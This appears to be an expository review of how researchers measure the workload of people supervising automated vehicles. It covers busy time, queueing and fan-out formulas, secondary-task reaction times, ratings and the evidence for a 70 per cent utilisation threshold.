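# Measuring the workload of people who supervise automated systems: busy time, secondary-task reaction times and ratings

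## What supervisors do, and what spare mental capacity means

Researchers who study mental workload try to measure how much of a person's limited mental capacity a job takes up, and how much is left for something new. This work is part of human factors, the study of people at work with machines. The workload of people who supervise automated systems is hard to measure because most of the time they do very little that others can observe.

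An operator might supervise four drones on one screen. The drones fly themselves along routes that the operator set at the start of the shift. About every ten minutes, one of them needs input, such as a new search area or a decision on whether the shape in its video is a truck. Between requests, the operator only watches. If one drone loses engine power while another is waiting for an answer, how well the operator copes depends on how much spare mental capacity they had at that moment. Ten minutes of smooth flying beforehand don't show how much that was.

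*Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013) describes a four-hour laboratory simulation of this kind of shift, in which operators of several unmanned vehicles had to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. As the hours passed, the participants became worse at keeping their attention on the job, but their reaction times to events the system generated mostly became shorter. Practice with the simulator could explain the faster reactions. Even so, either result alone would have given a misleading impression of how the participants were doing.

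### Supervising machines and teaming with them

In supervisory control, a person gives an automated system goals, watches it and steps in when needed, while the system handles the moment-to-moment control. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) quotes a more technical definition, in which the human is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the control loop itself through its own sensors and effectors. Because operators receive information continually but act only occasionally, they can be taking in a great deal of information while doing almost nothing observable.

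*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five supervisor roles, taken from Sheridan and usually performed in this order: planning, teaching (instructing the machine), monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. The drone operator plans and instructs before take-off and spends most of the shift monitoring. How much the operator has to intervene depends partly on how good the planning was.

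A supervisor's work also depends on how much the automation may do unasked. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale of automation. At step 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion only if the human approves. At step 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the operator stops paying attention, suggestions are therefore held up at step 5 but all carried out at step 6. At step 10, the computer acts alone and ignores the human, who can only keep watch. Chen and colleagues warn that this leads to complacency.

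Human-autonomy teaming is the newer term for people and largely self-directed machines working on a shared task. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* counts a machine as a teammate only if it can direct itself to some degree, has its own role and depends on the humans as they depend on it; 76 articles met this definition. The border with supervisory control is not sharp, and Pina and colleagues call a supervisor and an automated platform a "team". For workload, the practical difference is probably communication, because a machine that sends reports, questions and answers gives the operator more messages to read.

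### Taskload, mental workload and performance

Taskload is the number, frequency and difficulty of the tasks an operator is given. An experimenter can work it out from the schedule. Mental workload is how much of the operator's limited mental capacity those tasks take up, and spare capacity is what remains for something new or unexpected. Performance is how well the operator does the job.

Supervising four drones with a request every ten minutes is the same taskload for a veteran and for someone in their first week, but the workload almost certainly differs. More generally, Pina and colleagues note that workload is specific to the person as well as to the task. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, a systematic review, finds that "mental workload" is used both for the amount of work and for how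 that work interacts with a particular person's resources.

The definition of workload as a share of capacity comes from *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a 1986 handbook chapter by O'Donnell and Eggemeier that later reviewers still rely on. Longo, Wickens and colleagues reviewed 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload* (2022) and concluded that the field has not agreed on one. Some of the disagreement is only about wording, but one difference affects how overload is scored. A share of capacity stops at 100 per cent, so an operator with slightly too much to do would get the same score as one with far too much. Some researchers instead define workload as the difference between the capacity a task requires and the capacity available, which would also show how far each operator is beyond their limit.

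### The limits of primary-task performance

The obvious way to find out whether operators have too much to do is to look at how well they do their job. The primary task is the job whose workload a researcher wants to measure. For the drone operator, the researcher might count targets found, routes corrected or drones lost.

O'Donnell and Eggemeier use a schematic curve of performance against workload to show why primary-task performance can be a poor measure of workload. The curve is flat at low and moderate workload because operators respond to a harder job by working harder and drawing on spare capacity. An operator with half their capacity free can therefore perform as well as one with almost none. Once spare capacity runs out, performance falls as workload rises, until it is so poor that more load hardly changes it. Primary-task performance tracks workload only on the slope in the middle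 of the curve.

The curve is a hypothesis, though experiments support its flat part. In a 1970 flight-simulator study cited by O'Donnell and Eggemeier, more turbulence did not significantly change pilots' error on the approach path, but their ratings of how hard the aircraft was to handle differed between some conditions. In a 1983 memory experiment, presenting items faster had no detectable effect on recall errors but substantially raised participants' workload ratings. Primary-task measures can work well on the slope. In a 1972 simulator study, pilots made roughly ten times as many procedural errors with a conventional control system as with one that let them command the aircraft's manoeuvres directly. O'Donnell and Eggemeier concede that there is no method for predicting which part of the curve a given job will fall on. Training and changes of strategy also lengthen the flat part.

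Supervisors spend most of their time on that flat part, and automation flattens it further, because when the drones fly well by themselves, a good mission result is largely due to the drones. Eggemeier's *Workload Metrics for System Evaluation* (1984) distinguishes two questions a designer may have: whether an overload exists now, and whether one could arise if something else, such as an equipment failure, added to the load. A designer can answer the first from primary-task performance. The second is the one that matters for the operator with the failing engine, and answering it requires a measure that responds to workload while performance is still good.

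Many authors draw the curve of performance against workload as an inverted U, with performance also poor under underload, when there is so little to do that attention drifts. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* is a recent example. The evidence from supervisors is less clear. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles*, an MIT thesis, found that low workload did not necessarily harm performance, although the operators were distracted most of the time. Whichever shape is right, good performance is weak evidence that an operator was ready for more work.

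### Three accounts of limited capacity

Psychologists have described the limit on mental capacity in three main ways, and "spare" capacity means something different in each. Wickens, one of the researchers involved, covers all three in his 2008 history, *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*.

The oldest account is the single-channel model. In the version that Broadbent and Welford held in the 1960s and early 1970s, attention is an all-or-none bottleneck, so a person handles one demanding task at a time and everything else waits. Pashler later narrowed the bottleneck to one stage, choosing a response, and let perception and thinking overlap more freely. On this account, spare capacity is free time. An operator who is busy for 18 minutes of an hour has 42 minutes to spare, and a failing drone has to wait only if it fails during those 18 minutes. In *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature*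 (2007), Cain reports a simple form of the idea, in which an operator is fully engaged until a task is done and then is idle or starts another. Cain doubts that this fits the many experiments in which two simultaneous tasks interfere with each other, unless people are actually switching between them.

Kahneman's 1973 book on attention replaced the bottleneck with a single shared pool of mental effort. A task may use a third of the pool, leaving room for a second task to run beside it, and performance suffers when the two together need more than the pool holds. On this view, spare capacity is the unused part of the pool, and free time is a poor guide to it. An operator who stares at four video feeds looking for one truck may be exerting a lot of effort during minutes when a log of mouse clicks would show no activity. Cain notes that people may class monitoring as low workload even though sustaining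 attention is difficult. In the last chapter of his book, Kahneman acknowledged that some interference between tasks was related to their structure and that a single pool could not explain it.

Wickens built his own account on that leftover. He compared more than 50 experiments on doing two things at once and looked for cases in which making one task harder did no damage to the other. Such cases should not exist if both tasks draw on one pool. They turned up when the tasks used different mental equipment, so Wickens proposed several separate resources, divided along four lines:

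- perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and carrying out an action
- spatial material, as against words
- seeing, as against hearing
- within seeing, the sharp central vision that reads text, as against the wide-field vision that keeps a walker upright or a car in its lane

Spare capacity is now room in a particular resource. The drone operator's eyes may be full while the ears are nearly idle.

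Wickens also gives a simple way to calculate interference between two tasks. Each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four lines on which both tasks make demands on the same side, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose searching the video is difficult (2) and taking in a message is easy (1). If the message is written, the two tasks share three demands (perceiving and thinking, the eyes, and central vision), and the total is 6. If the same message is spoken, they share only perceiving and thinking, and the total drops to 4.

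In a driving simulator, a slightly modified version of this formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how much a second task disturbed drivers' responses to hazards, and 92 per cent for the second task itself. The fit is impressive, but it rests on only nine experimental conditions. The formula failed for lane keeping. Wickens attributes this to drivers protecting their lane keeping at the expense of other things, and to this version of the formula leaving out wide-field vision.

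Other researchers have divided mental capacity further, in one scheme into 17 resources, and with that many it is hard to say what evidence would count against adding another. Wickens says his own model can rank designs against each other but cannot show whether a given load is acceptable. He sees its main use as predicting how badly performance will fail once several tasks together exceed capacity. While the operator has capacity left, the total demand matters more than how it is divided among resources. The separate resources may therefore make little difference to the operator of four quiet drones until an engine fails, when they may matter a good deal.

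So far, spare capacity has meant total capacity minus workload, which assumes that total capacity stays constant. Longo and colleagues describe a theory of malleable attentional resources, in which capacity shrinks when a job demands little. If that is right, an operator who uses a tenth of normal capacity does not have the other nine tenths available.

### The three measures

Utilisation, also called percent busy time, is the time an operator spends busy with tasks divided by the total time, so 18 busy minutes in an hour give 0.3, or 30 per cent. A secondary task is a lower-priority task that the operator does alongside the primary one. Reaction time to the secondary task indicates spare capacity, because an operator with little left over should respond late. The operator's own rating is one or more numbers for how demanding the work was.

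Wait time is how long a vehicle needs the operator's attention without getting it, and it tends to grow when the operator is busy. Reaction time runs from the appearance of a signal or message to the start of the response and does not include the time to complete the response. The detection response task (DRT) is a standard secondary task in which the operator presses a button in response to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds. An embedded secondary task is a natural part of the job, such as answering chat messages. The best-known rating questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which operators rate six aspects of workload.

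Each measure fits best with a different account of mental capacity. Utilisation makes most sense if the mind is a single channel, since it treats every minute as either taken or free. Ratings assume, as O'Donnell and Eggemeier spell out, that people feel the effort they spend and can report it accurately, and they usually give one overall impression. A secondary task can probe a particular resource, but Pina and colleagues warn that it may greatly underestimate a change in workload if the primary task has become harder for the eyes and the secondary task uses the ears. Given these differences, the measures can be expected to disagree sometimes. Researchers call it dissociation when two workload measures move in different directions, or when one moves and the other does not.

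### How to judge a workload measure

The first of O'Donnell and Eggemeier's five criteria for workload measures is sensitivity, which means that a measure must register real differences in workload. A measure can be sensitive to one kind of demand but not another. Cain summarises a series of aircraft-simulator experiments in which Wierwille and colleagues made different parts of the job harder and tested many measures at once. When they raised the load on perception, 7 of 14 measures responded. When they raised the load on communication or on thinking, 7 of 16 did.

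The second criterion is diagnosticity, which is how well a measure identifies the cause of high workload. An overall rating may show that the drone operator is struggling, but not whether the cause is the video, the decisions or the controls. O'Donnell and Eggemeier score secondary tasks high on diagnosticity and ratings low. They suggest using a broad measure first to see whether there is a problem, then a narrower one to locate it.

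Intrusion on the work is mainly a concern with secondary tasks. Eggemeier says to avoid it because a distracting test is dangerous in live operations and because it spoils the result. Once the added task makes the operator fly worse, the researcher is no longer measuring the load of doing the original job properly. The remaining two criteria are how much equipment and training a measure needs and whether operators accept it. An experienced operator who finds a test artificial may ignore it, and slow responses will then look like overload.

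Cain lists several criteria that researchers added later, including speed, because a slow measure can miss a brief peak in workload. Selectivity means that a measure responds to demands on capacity and not to unrelated things such as emotional stress. Not everyone accepts this criterion, and it is hard to apply in an emergency, when fear and extra work arrive together. Reliability means that repeated measurements agree closely enough for the effect under study to be detected. If an operator's score with the same four drones changes more from one day to the next than the average score changes between two drones and four, a single reading is almost no use for judging how many drones that operator can handle.

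## Busy time in theory: queues, waiting and the number of vehicles one person can handle

An operator's workload matters mainly because vehicles have to wait when the operator is busy. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, uses utilisation to calculate the expected wait by treating the operator as a server who deals with one customer at a time. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe such a model, in which the customers are vehicles that need help to return to an acceptable level of performance.

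### From utilisation to waiting time

In a queue, utilisation is the arrival rate of requests multiplied by the mean service time, the average time the operator takes to handle one request. With 1.5 requests a minute and 20 seconds for each, the operator is busy for 30 seconds of every minute, so utilisation is 0.5. This product equals busy time divided by total time as long as the operator handles every request. If requests arrive faster than the operator can handle them, the product rises above 1 and the queue keeps growing, but the measured share of time spent busy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

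How long a request waits also depends on how irregular the work is. The simplest model has random arrivals, so a request is equally likely at any moment, and exponentially distributed service times, with many short tasks and a few long ones. When service times are exponential, the expected time remaining on a task is always the full mean service time, *s*, however long the operator has already spent on it. A new request therefore waits *s* on average for every request ahead of it, including the one in progress.

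That is enough to derive the mean wait, *w*. Each request spends *w* + *s* in the system, so if λ is the arrival rate, a newcomer finds λ(*w* + *s*) requests ahead of it on average. Multiplying by *s* gives the wait, and since λ*s* is the utilisation, *u*:

*w* = *u*(*w* + *s*), and so *w* = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

For tasks that take 20 seconds on average, the formula gives these waits:

| Utilisation | Requests per minute | Mean wait, in order of arrival | Mean wait for a rare urgent request that goes to the front |
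|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 20 s | 10 s |
| 60% | 1.8 | 30 s | 12 s |
| 70% | 2.1 | 47 s | 14 s |
| 80% | 2.4 | 80 s | 16 s |
| 90% | 2.7 | 180 s | 18 s |

Waits grow at an increasing rate as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. One more percentage point of utilisation adds about 0.8 seconds to the wait at 50 per cent, 2.2 seconds at 70 and 20 seconds at 90. The 70 per cent limit often quoted for operators comes from simulator experiments, and if it is real, it must be due to people or their particular tasks. A designer can derive a limit from the formula only after deciding how long a vehicle may wait. If a mean wait of 60 seconds is acceptable, utilisation can reach 75 per cent with 20-second tasks, but only 50 per cent with one-minute tasks.

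The last column of the table is for an operator who finishes the current task and then goes straight to the emergency. Even at 90 per cent utilisation, the failing drone waits only 18 seconds on average, while the routine requests wait longer. High utilisation is therefore much less dangerous if the operator can tell at once which request is urgent. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to notice the emergency, which may well be the larger problem.

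Several of the model's assumptions make its predicted waits longer than they would be in practice. Vehicles wait because requests are irregular. If a 20-second request came exactly every 22 seconds, the operator would be busy about 90 per cent of the time, but no vehicle would ever wait. The formula also allows a queue of any length, whereas with four drones making one request each, at most three can wait while the operator serves the other. Finally, the formula gives a long-run average, and at 90 per cent utilisation a queue that starts empty may take hours to approach it.

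Averaging over a shift has the opposite effect. An hour at 50 per cent utilisation could be half an hour at 90 per cent and half an hour at 10 per cent. Nine out of ten requests would then arrive in the busy half, so the 20-second wait the formula gives for 50 per cent would be far too short.

### How many vehicles: fan-out

The same accounting of time leads to an estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle, which robotics researchers call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it along with neglect time, the time for which a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back up to that level. The formula is:

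fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone can fly alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 180/30 + 1 = 7 drones. While one drone flies by itself, the operator has time to give six others 30 seconds each.

Fan-out is the number of vehicles at which the operator's utilisation reaches 100 per cent. For these drones it is seven, so five of them would mean a utilisation of five sevenths, or 71 per cent. Fan-out works as a capacity only if no two vehicles need help at the same time. Nehme and Cummings point out that the formula assumes this, and also assumes that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs something and always attends to the right one. They say that these assumptions cannot hold.

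Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles), therefore added wait time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds for attention, the estimate falls from 7 to 180/50 + 1, or 4.6. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

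### Where the waiting comes from

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three sources of wait time. A vehicle waits during an interaction while the operator works out what to do, which the formula already counts as interaction time. It also waits in the queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, and it waits when the operator does not realise that it needs anything because they have lost situation awareness, the understanding of what is going on and what is about to happen.

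To measure the three, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated UAVs on a mission to attack air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most conditions, armed and fired the weapons. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13. There were four versions of the scheduling display, with three people on each:

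- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- a timeline on which the computer also marked busy periods ahead and recommended changes
- a timeline with automation that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Waits during interaction averaged 81.5 seconds and waits in the queue 35 seconds. Waits from lost situation awareness varied widely but averaged 263.7 seconds. They made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the harder sessions' figures into the revised formula, estimated capacity was 36 to 67 per cent lower than without wait times, depending on the display. The smallest drop, 36 per cent, was for the most automated display, which should have produced little queueing. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays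 are uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising.

The experimenters recorded lost situation awareness whenever a vehicle needed attention and the operator was not engaged in any task. The operator may have spent some of that time thinking, which a log of clicks would miss, so utilisation calculated from the log would count all of it as free time. Most of the waiting in this experiment therefore happened while the operator appeared to be free. The queueing formula leaves out this kind of waiting because in it the operator starts on the next request as soon as it can be served.

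For participants whose display recommended schedule changes, busy time included a lot of work that a better display would have spared them. They became fixated on smoothing out busy periods that the computer predicted. They spent their free moments requesting new target times, lost track of the vehicles and ended up with long queues late in the harder sessions.

Cummings and Mitchell object on related grounds that utilisation is a "gross measure", because it lumps together different kinds of interaction time. They say the original fan-out formula has the same weakness. Lumping them together matters partly because waits depend on task length as well as utilisation. In the queueing formula, 70 per cent utilisation gives a mean wait of 47 seconds for 20-second tasks and 280 seconds for two-minute tasks.

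The revised formula is also flawed, because it counts some time twice. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, and those seconds are already counted as the other drone's interaction time. This double counting should make the estimates too low. Waits caused by lost situation awareness are easier to justify including in the denominator, because they do take up the operator's working time.

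In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested the wait-time formula's estimates, which are supposed to be an upper limit on how many robots one person can handle, and found them too low. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Sessions lasted eight minutes, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. Teams of six collected more objects than teams of two or four, but teams of eight collected no more than teams of six. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots, so the best team size was between four and six. The formula gave fairly similar estimates whichever team size the measurements came from, but all of them were below the observed best.

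The original formula did worse in a different way. Its estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots the person was controlling, and was about right only when Crandall and Cummings used data from six or eight robots. Neglect time depended on the operator as well as the robot. People with two robots had spare time and kept correcting routes that looked odd, which shortened the neglect periods. People with eight left each robot alone until it arrived, and also sent the robots deeper into the maze. Interaction time hardly changed, and the averages for the smallest and largest teams differed by only 2.3 seconds.

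This is also a problem for utilisation as a measure, because some of an operator's busy time at low load is optional. An operator who gives two robots more attention than they need may be busy for half of the session and still have far more than half of their capacity free, if they can drop the extra work when something important comes up. They may not drop it, however, as the participants with the recommended schedule changes showed.

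### Do people really do one task at a time?

Queues and fan-out both treat the operator as a single channel. Cummings and Mitchell defend this assumption for complex problem-solving, saying that people can work on only one problem at a time, even if they switch quickly. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested the single-channel idea against the single-resource and multiple-resource accounts in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*. They had 36 student pilots (24 according to the abstract) fly simulated missions with one UAV and with two, each UAV on its own workstation. The pilots flew to several targets and reported what they saw there, searched the camera picture for camouflaged targets on the way, and watched four gauges for system failures. A third steered by hand and got all information visually. Another third heard the instructions and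 failure alarms. The rest had an autopilot, which makes their job the closest to supervisory control.

If people strictly do one thing at a time, two tasks that arrive together should take as long as the sum of their separate times. Wickens and colleagues found that most pairs of overlapping tasks, one on each workstation, took longer than that. Switching between the workstations apparently added time, most of all for pilots who had neither sound nor an autopilot. But when pilots could hear the failure alarms, inspecting a target on one workstation and dealing with a failure on the other took less time than the sum, so some of the work must have overlapped. There were too few of these pairs for a statistical test.

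The detection times for system failures are also consistent with this. With visual gauges and manual steering, the mean rose from 7.2 seconds with one UAV to 10.9 with two. With audible alarms, it rose only from 3.6 to 3.9 seconds. Pilots could not look at two screens at once, but they could hear an alarm from one while looking at the other.

Strict single-channel theory also predicts that if the second task has to wait until the first is finished, its response time should increase by one second for every second earlier it arrives. Wickens and colleagues found no such relationship (the correlation was 0.13) and concluded that pilots were not finishing one task before starting the next. This is probably weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction holds if the first task always takes the same time, but inspections and repairs vary in length. With the exponential service times of the queueing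 model, the expected time remaining is the same however long the first task has been running, so even a pilot who worked strictly in order would show no relationship. The pilots' task times may not have been exponential, but any variation in length flattens the predicted slope.

A similar problem affects their finding that pilots completed the first task faster when a second one arrived soon after it. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the pilots were making more effort. But the sample included only pairs in which the second task arrived before the first was complete, so whenever the second task arrived late, the first had to be a long one. This selection would produce some of the correlation of 0.68 even if no pilot had sped up.

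The two resource models did well on different tasks. For the single-resource model, Wickens and colleagues gave each task a difficulty score and added the scores of tasks that were active together. The totals correlated at 0.96 with how often pilots asked to have their instructions repeated and at 0.93 with how many camouflaged targets they found, although each correlation is based on only six conditions. For failures, the correlations were just 0.49 and 0.18, because a single pool of effort cannot explain why sound helps so much. The multiple-resource model predicted this benefit but underestimated it. Predicted interference fell by about 10 per cent, while detection times more than halved.

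People may also sometimes choose to handle tasks one at a time. In an experiment that Wickens and Dixon had reported a year earlier, audible alarms did not help pilots who were absorbed in inspecting a target. In the 2003 experiment, which offered small cash prizes for good performance, pilots detected nearly all the audible failures even during inspections. Wickens and colleagues infer that pilots can divide their attention when they have reason to. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two separate experiments. They conclude that a usable model needs elements of all three accounts. For a supervisor, the single channel seems a fair approximation when two problems both need the eyes and careful thought, but a poor one when an alarm is audible and simple to deal with.

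### Utilisation when tasks overlap or slow down

When tasks overlap, utilisation depends on how one counts the time. Suppose that in one minute an operator spends 40 seconds on one task and 30 on another, with 15 seconds of overlap. Adding the task times gives 70 seconds, or 117 per cent. Counting the overlap only once gives 55 seconds, or 92 per cent. Both figures are valid, but a threshold established with one method doesn't carry over to the other. Monitoring makes the problem worse, because Cummings and Mitchell's definition of utilisation includes perception, so an operator who watched the screens without a break would be at 100 per cent even if no requests came in.

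Time lost in switching between tasks has the opposite effect. If operators take longer over the same tasks when they come in pairs, a designer who times each task separately and multiplies by the arrival rate will underestimate utilisation.

A small slowdown can make waits much longer. If tasks take 20 seconds in quiet periods but 25 when the operator has several problems in mind, then at 2.1 requests a minute the slowdown raises utilisation from 70 to 87.5 per cent and the mean wait from 47 seconds to 175. At 2.4 requests a minute, utilisation would be 80 per cent with 20-second tasks, but with 25-second tasks the operator has no free time and the queue keeps growing. This could produce a real breaking point somewhere near 70 per cent, if that is where people start to slow down.

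Control engineers have built this effect into queueing models. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), service time depends on how busy the server has been. This relationship is modelled on the Yerkes-Dodson law, a psychological rule that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) summarises a result by Savla and Frazzoli for such a model. If all tasks are equally demanding, holding back each new task until recent utilisation falls below a suitable threshold lets the operator keep up with the highest possible arrival rate. The threshold has a clear purpose here, but its value depends on the curve the modellers chose to relate service time to utilisation.

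*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) adds the operator's choice of how thoroughly to do each task, with closer inspection taking longer on average. An operator under pressure could therefore keep utilisation down by looking less carefully at each image, and a record of busy time would not show the problem. In *Scheduling a Human Channel*, Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018) work out the best schedule for an operator who does worse when either too busy or not busy enough. The operator works without a break up to the maximum allowable utilisation, then alternates between work and rest. They take the minimum and maximum utilisation as given, so anyone using the schedule has to get both from experiments with real operators.

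## Busy time in simulator experiments

Experimenters look for such limits by recording how busy people are in a simulator and comparing that with how well they perform. The percentage the experimenters find depends a good deal on what they count as busy.

### What counts as busy

The narrowest measure of busy time is the total time the operator spends on control inputs, such as clicks and typing. If the simulator also records when each task window opens and closes, the experimenter can count the whole time a window is open, including any reading and deciding. With an eye tracker, the experimenter can add the time the operator spends looking at the map. An observer can also watch a video of the operator and classify each minute by written rules.

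Suppose that in ten minutes a drone operator spends 150 seconds entering commands, 210 seconds reading task windows and 240 seconds watching the map. Three ways of counting give three different results:

| What counts as busy | Busy time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Control inputs only | 150 s | 25% |
| Control inputs and reading task windows | 360 s | 60% |
| All of that and watching the map | 600 s | 100% |

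The effect on predicted waits is even larger. If 18 requests came in during those ten minutes, each took 20 seconds of reading and acting. The queueing formula from the previous section then gives a mean wait of 30 seconds. An analyst who logged only the control inputs would think that each request took about 8 seconds and would predict a mean wait of under 3 seconds. If map-watching also counts as busy time, the formula gives no finite wait, although the operator could presumably look away from the map as soon as a request arrived.

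None of these counts quite matches Cummings and Mitchell's definition, which includes perceiving and thinking. The operator may spend some of the 240 seconds at the map working out whether two drones will meet, and others just resting their eyes on the screen. These look the same in a log of the interface. A count based on the log can also be too high, since a task window may stay open while the operator thinks about something unrelated.

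Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, recorded the same people by two methods. In one, the simulator counted participants as busy whenever they were reading or answering a chat message, or were in a window for comparing schedules, identifying a target, creating a search task or approving a missile launch. It did not count monitoring as busy time.

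Hart also filmed the participants and sorted their time into three attention states. In directed attention, they appeared focused on the interface and did nothing else. In divided attention, they kept their eyes on it while eating, talking or playing a game on the same screen. When distracted, they were not attending to it at all. The coder noted each change of activity and its time. Three raters agreed completely on 5 of the 30 recordings, presumably the ones Hart used to check agreement. The rules are easy to apply because they concern visible behaviour, but a coder following them would class daydreaming while staring at the map as directed attention.

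Participants were busy for an average of 11.4 per cent of the session under the window rule, but the video showed them looking at the interface for 56 per cent of it. A claim about the effects of a given utilisation therefore means little unless the reader knows how the experimenter measured busy time.

### Where the 70 per cent threshold comes from

Papers on supervisory control often state that performance drops once operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Hart also makes this claim, citing Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, Rouse's 1983 book on engineering models of human-machine interaction, and a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) summarises the findings of Schmidt's analysis and the 2007 experiment, which measured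 different things.

Schmidt used simulations of air traffic control to find out how long the controllers' tasks took, and a queueing model to relate the time required to the time available. The average delay to a task rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 per cent. Delays in a queue rise this way even if the operator works equally well throughout, so at least part of the increase probably comes from the queueing itself, although Schmidt's model may have differed from the simple queueing formula. The increase is a good reason not to plan for high utilisation when delays are harmful, but it doesn't show that controllers start to make worse decisions at 70 per cent.

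Cummings and Guerlain measured how well participants redirected cruise missiles to new targets, and found that performance fell significantly when utilisation exceeded 70 per cent. Lee and colleagues consider the threshold robust because the experiment varied the number of targets, the workload and the complexity of the scenarios, and because the same figure appeared in a 2010 study of people controlling several UAVs with planning software. Cummings worked on both studies, so they may well have counted busy time in similar ways. That would make their agreement less surprising, and the agreement doesn't help a designer who counts busy time differently. Also, if performance declines steadily as people get busier, those above 70 per cent will do worse than those below it, but the same will be true at 60 or 80 per cent. Evidence for a break at 70 per cent would have to show that the decline gets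 steeper there.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment covering the whole range of utilisation from 33 to 90 per cent. Twenty-eight people from a university, none with experience of air traffic control, set the speed of incoming aircraft to keep them from coming too close to others on the screen. Each interval began with a break of 7.5 to 30 seconds, followed by continuous work until work made up about 90 per cent of the interval. Utilisation at any moment was the share of the interval so far spent working. After a 30-second break and 15 seconds of work, for example, it was 15/45, or 33 per cent.

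Errors rose gradually with utilisation. Lee and colleagues fitted a straight line, on which participants failed to prevent a conflict in 28 per cent of cases at 33 per cent utilisation, 33 per cent of cases at 70 per cent utilisation and 36 per cent of cases at 90 per cent utilisation. They take this as evidence of a linear relationship, in which case 70 per cent would not be a special point. However, they report no other fit, so they could have missed a mild bend.

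A more serious problem is that aircraft came just as fast during work periods at 33 per cent utilisation as at 90, with a new one appearing as soon as the participant had dealt with the last. High utilisation in this experiment meant that work periods were long relative to breaks. In most supervisory jobs it means that requests come faster or take longer to handle. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how breaks affect errors, but it provides little evidence for or against a threshold for the operator of four drones.

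Lee and colleagues point out that an average utilisation of 70 per cent over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work and a 6-minute break, or two cycles of 7 minutes of work and 3 of rest. In their data, the pattern made no difference to error rates, which were between 33 and 35 per cent for all four break lengths, did not depend on the kind of interval that came before, and did not rise over a session. Even a break of 7.5 seconds seems to have been enough to stop the effects of the work from accumulating. But no session lasted more than 20 minutes, and none of the breaks was long enough for attention to drift very far. Devlin and colleagues, who write about people commanding drones, cite several earlier studies in which a change in demand affected later performance, known as a workload history effect. Where there is such an effect, two shifts with the same average utilisation can leave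 the operator in different states when an engine fails.

A designer of a drone station can reasonably use 70 per cent busy time, a figure from air traffic control and missile retargeting, as a warning level if busy time is counted as in the missile experiments. There is little reason to expect the same figure to apply to a job with longer tasks, less frequent requests or a different way of counting busy time.

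### Longer waits for attention at high utilisation

Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, looked for a quantitative relation between how busy operators are and how long vehicles wait because nobody is attending to them, rather than a threshold that separates operators who cope from those who don't. They wanted the relation for a discrete-event simulation, a computer model that jumps from one event to the next, such as a vehicle needing help or an operator finishing a task, and keeps track of what is waiting.

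Donmez and colleagues added a delay for inefficient attention, which the queueing formula leaves out, and made its length depend on the operator's utilisation. In their model, when an operator is busy, requests therefore stay in the queue for longer and also go unnoticed for longer.

To see whether real operators behave like this, they ran an experiment in which 74 participants supervised a mix of unmanned vehicles. High utilisation had a statistically significant association with longer waits due to inattention. Adding the measured relation to the simulation made it reproduce the experimental data more accurately and make better predictions for other combinations of vehicles. The better predictions are more persuasive, because adding a curve taken from a set of data should improve a model's fit to the same data.

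The association doesn't establish that being busy makes people notice things later. Some participants may have been slow both at their tasks, which raised their utilisation, and at spotting vehicles in trouble. Assigning fewer vehicles will shorten the delays if busy time causes them, but training or selection might do more if slow people account for most of the association.

The finding fits Cummings and Mitchell's observation that most waiting happened while the operator appeared to be free. If those lapses get longer as operators get busier, an operator at 80 per cent utilisation is not fully available for the remaining 20 per cent, because some of that time goes on finding out what needs doing.

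### Four hours with very little to do

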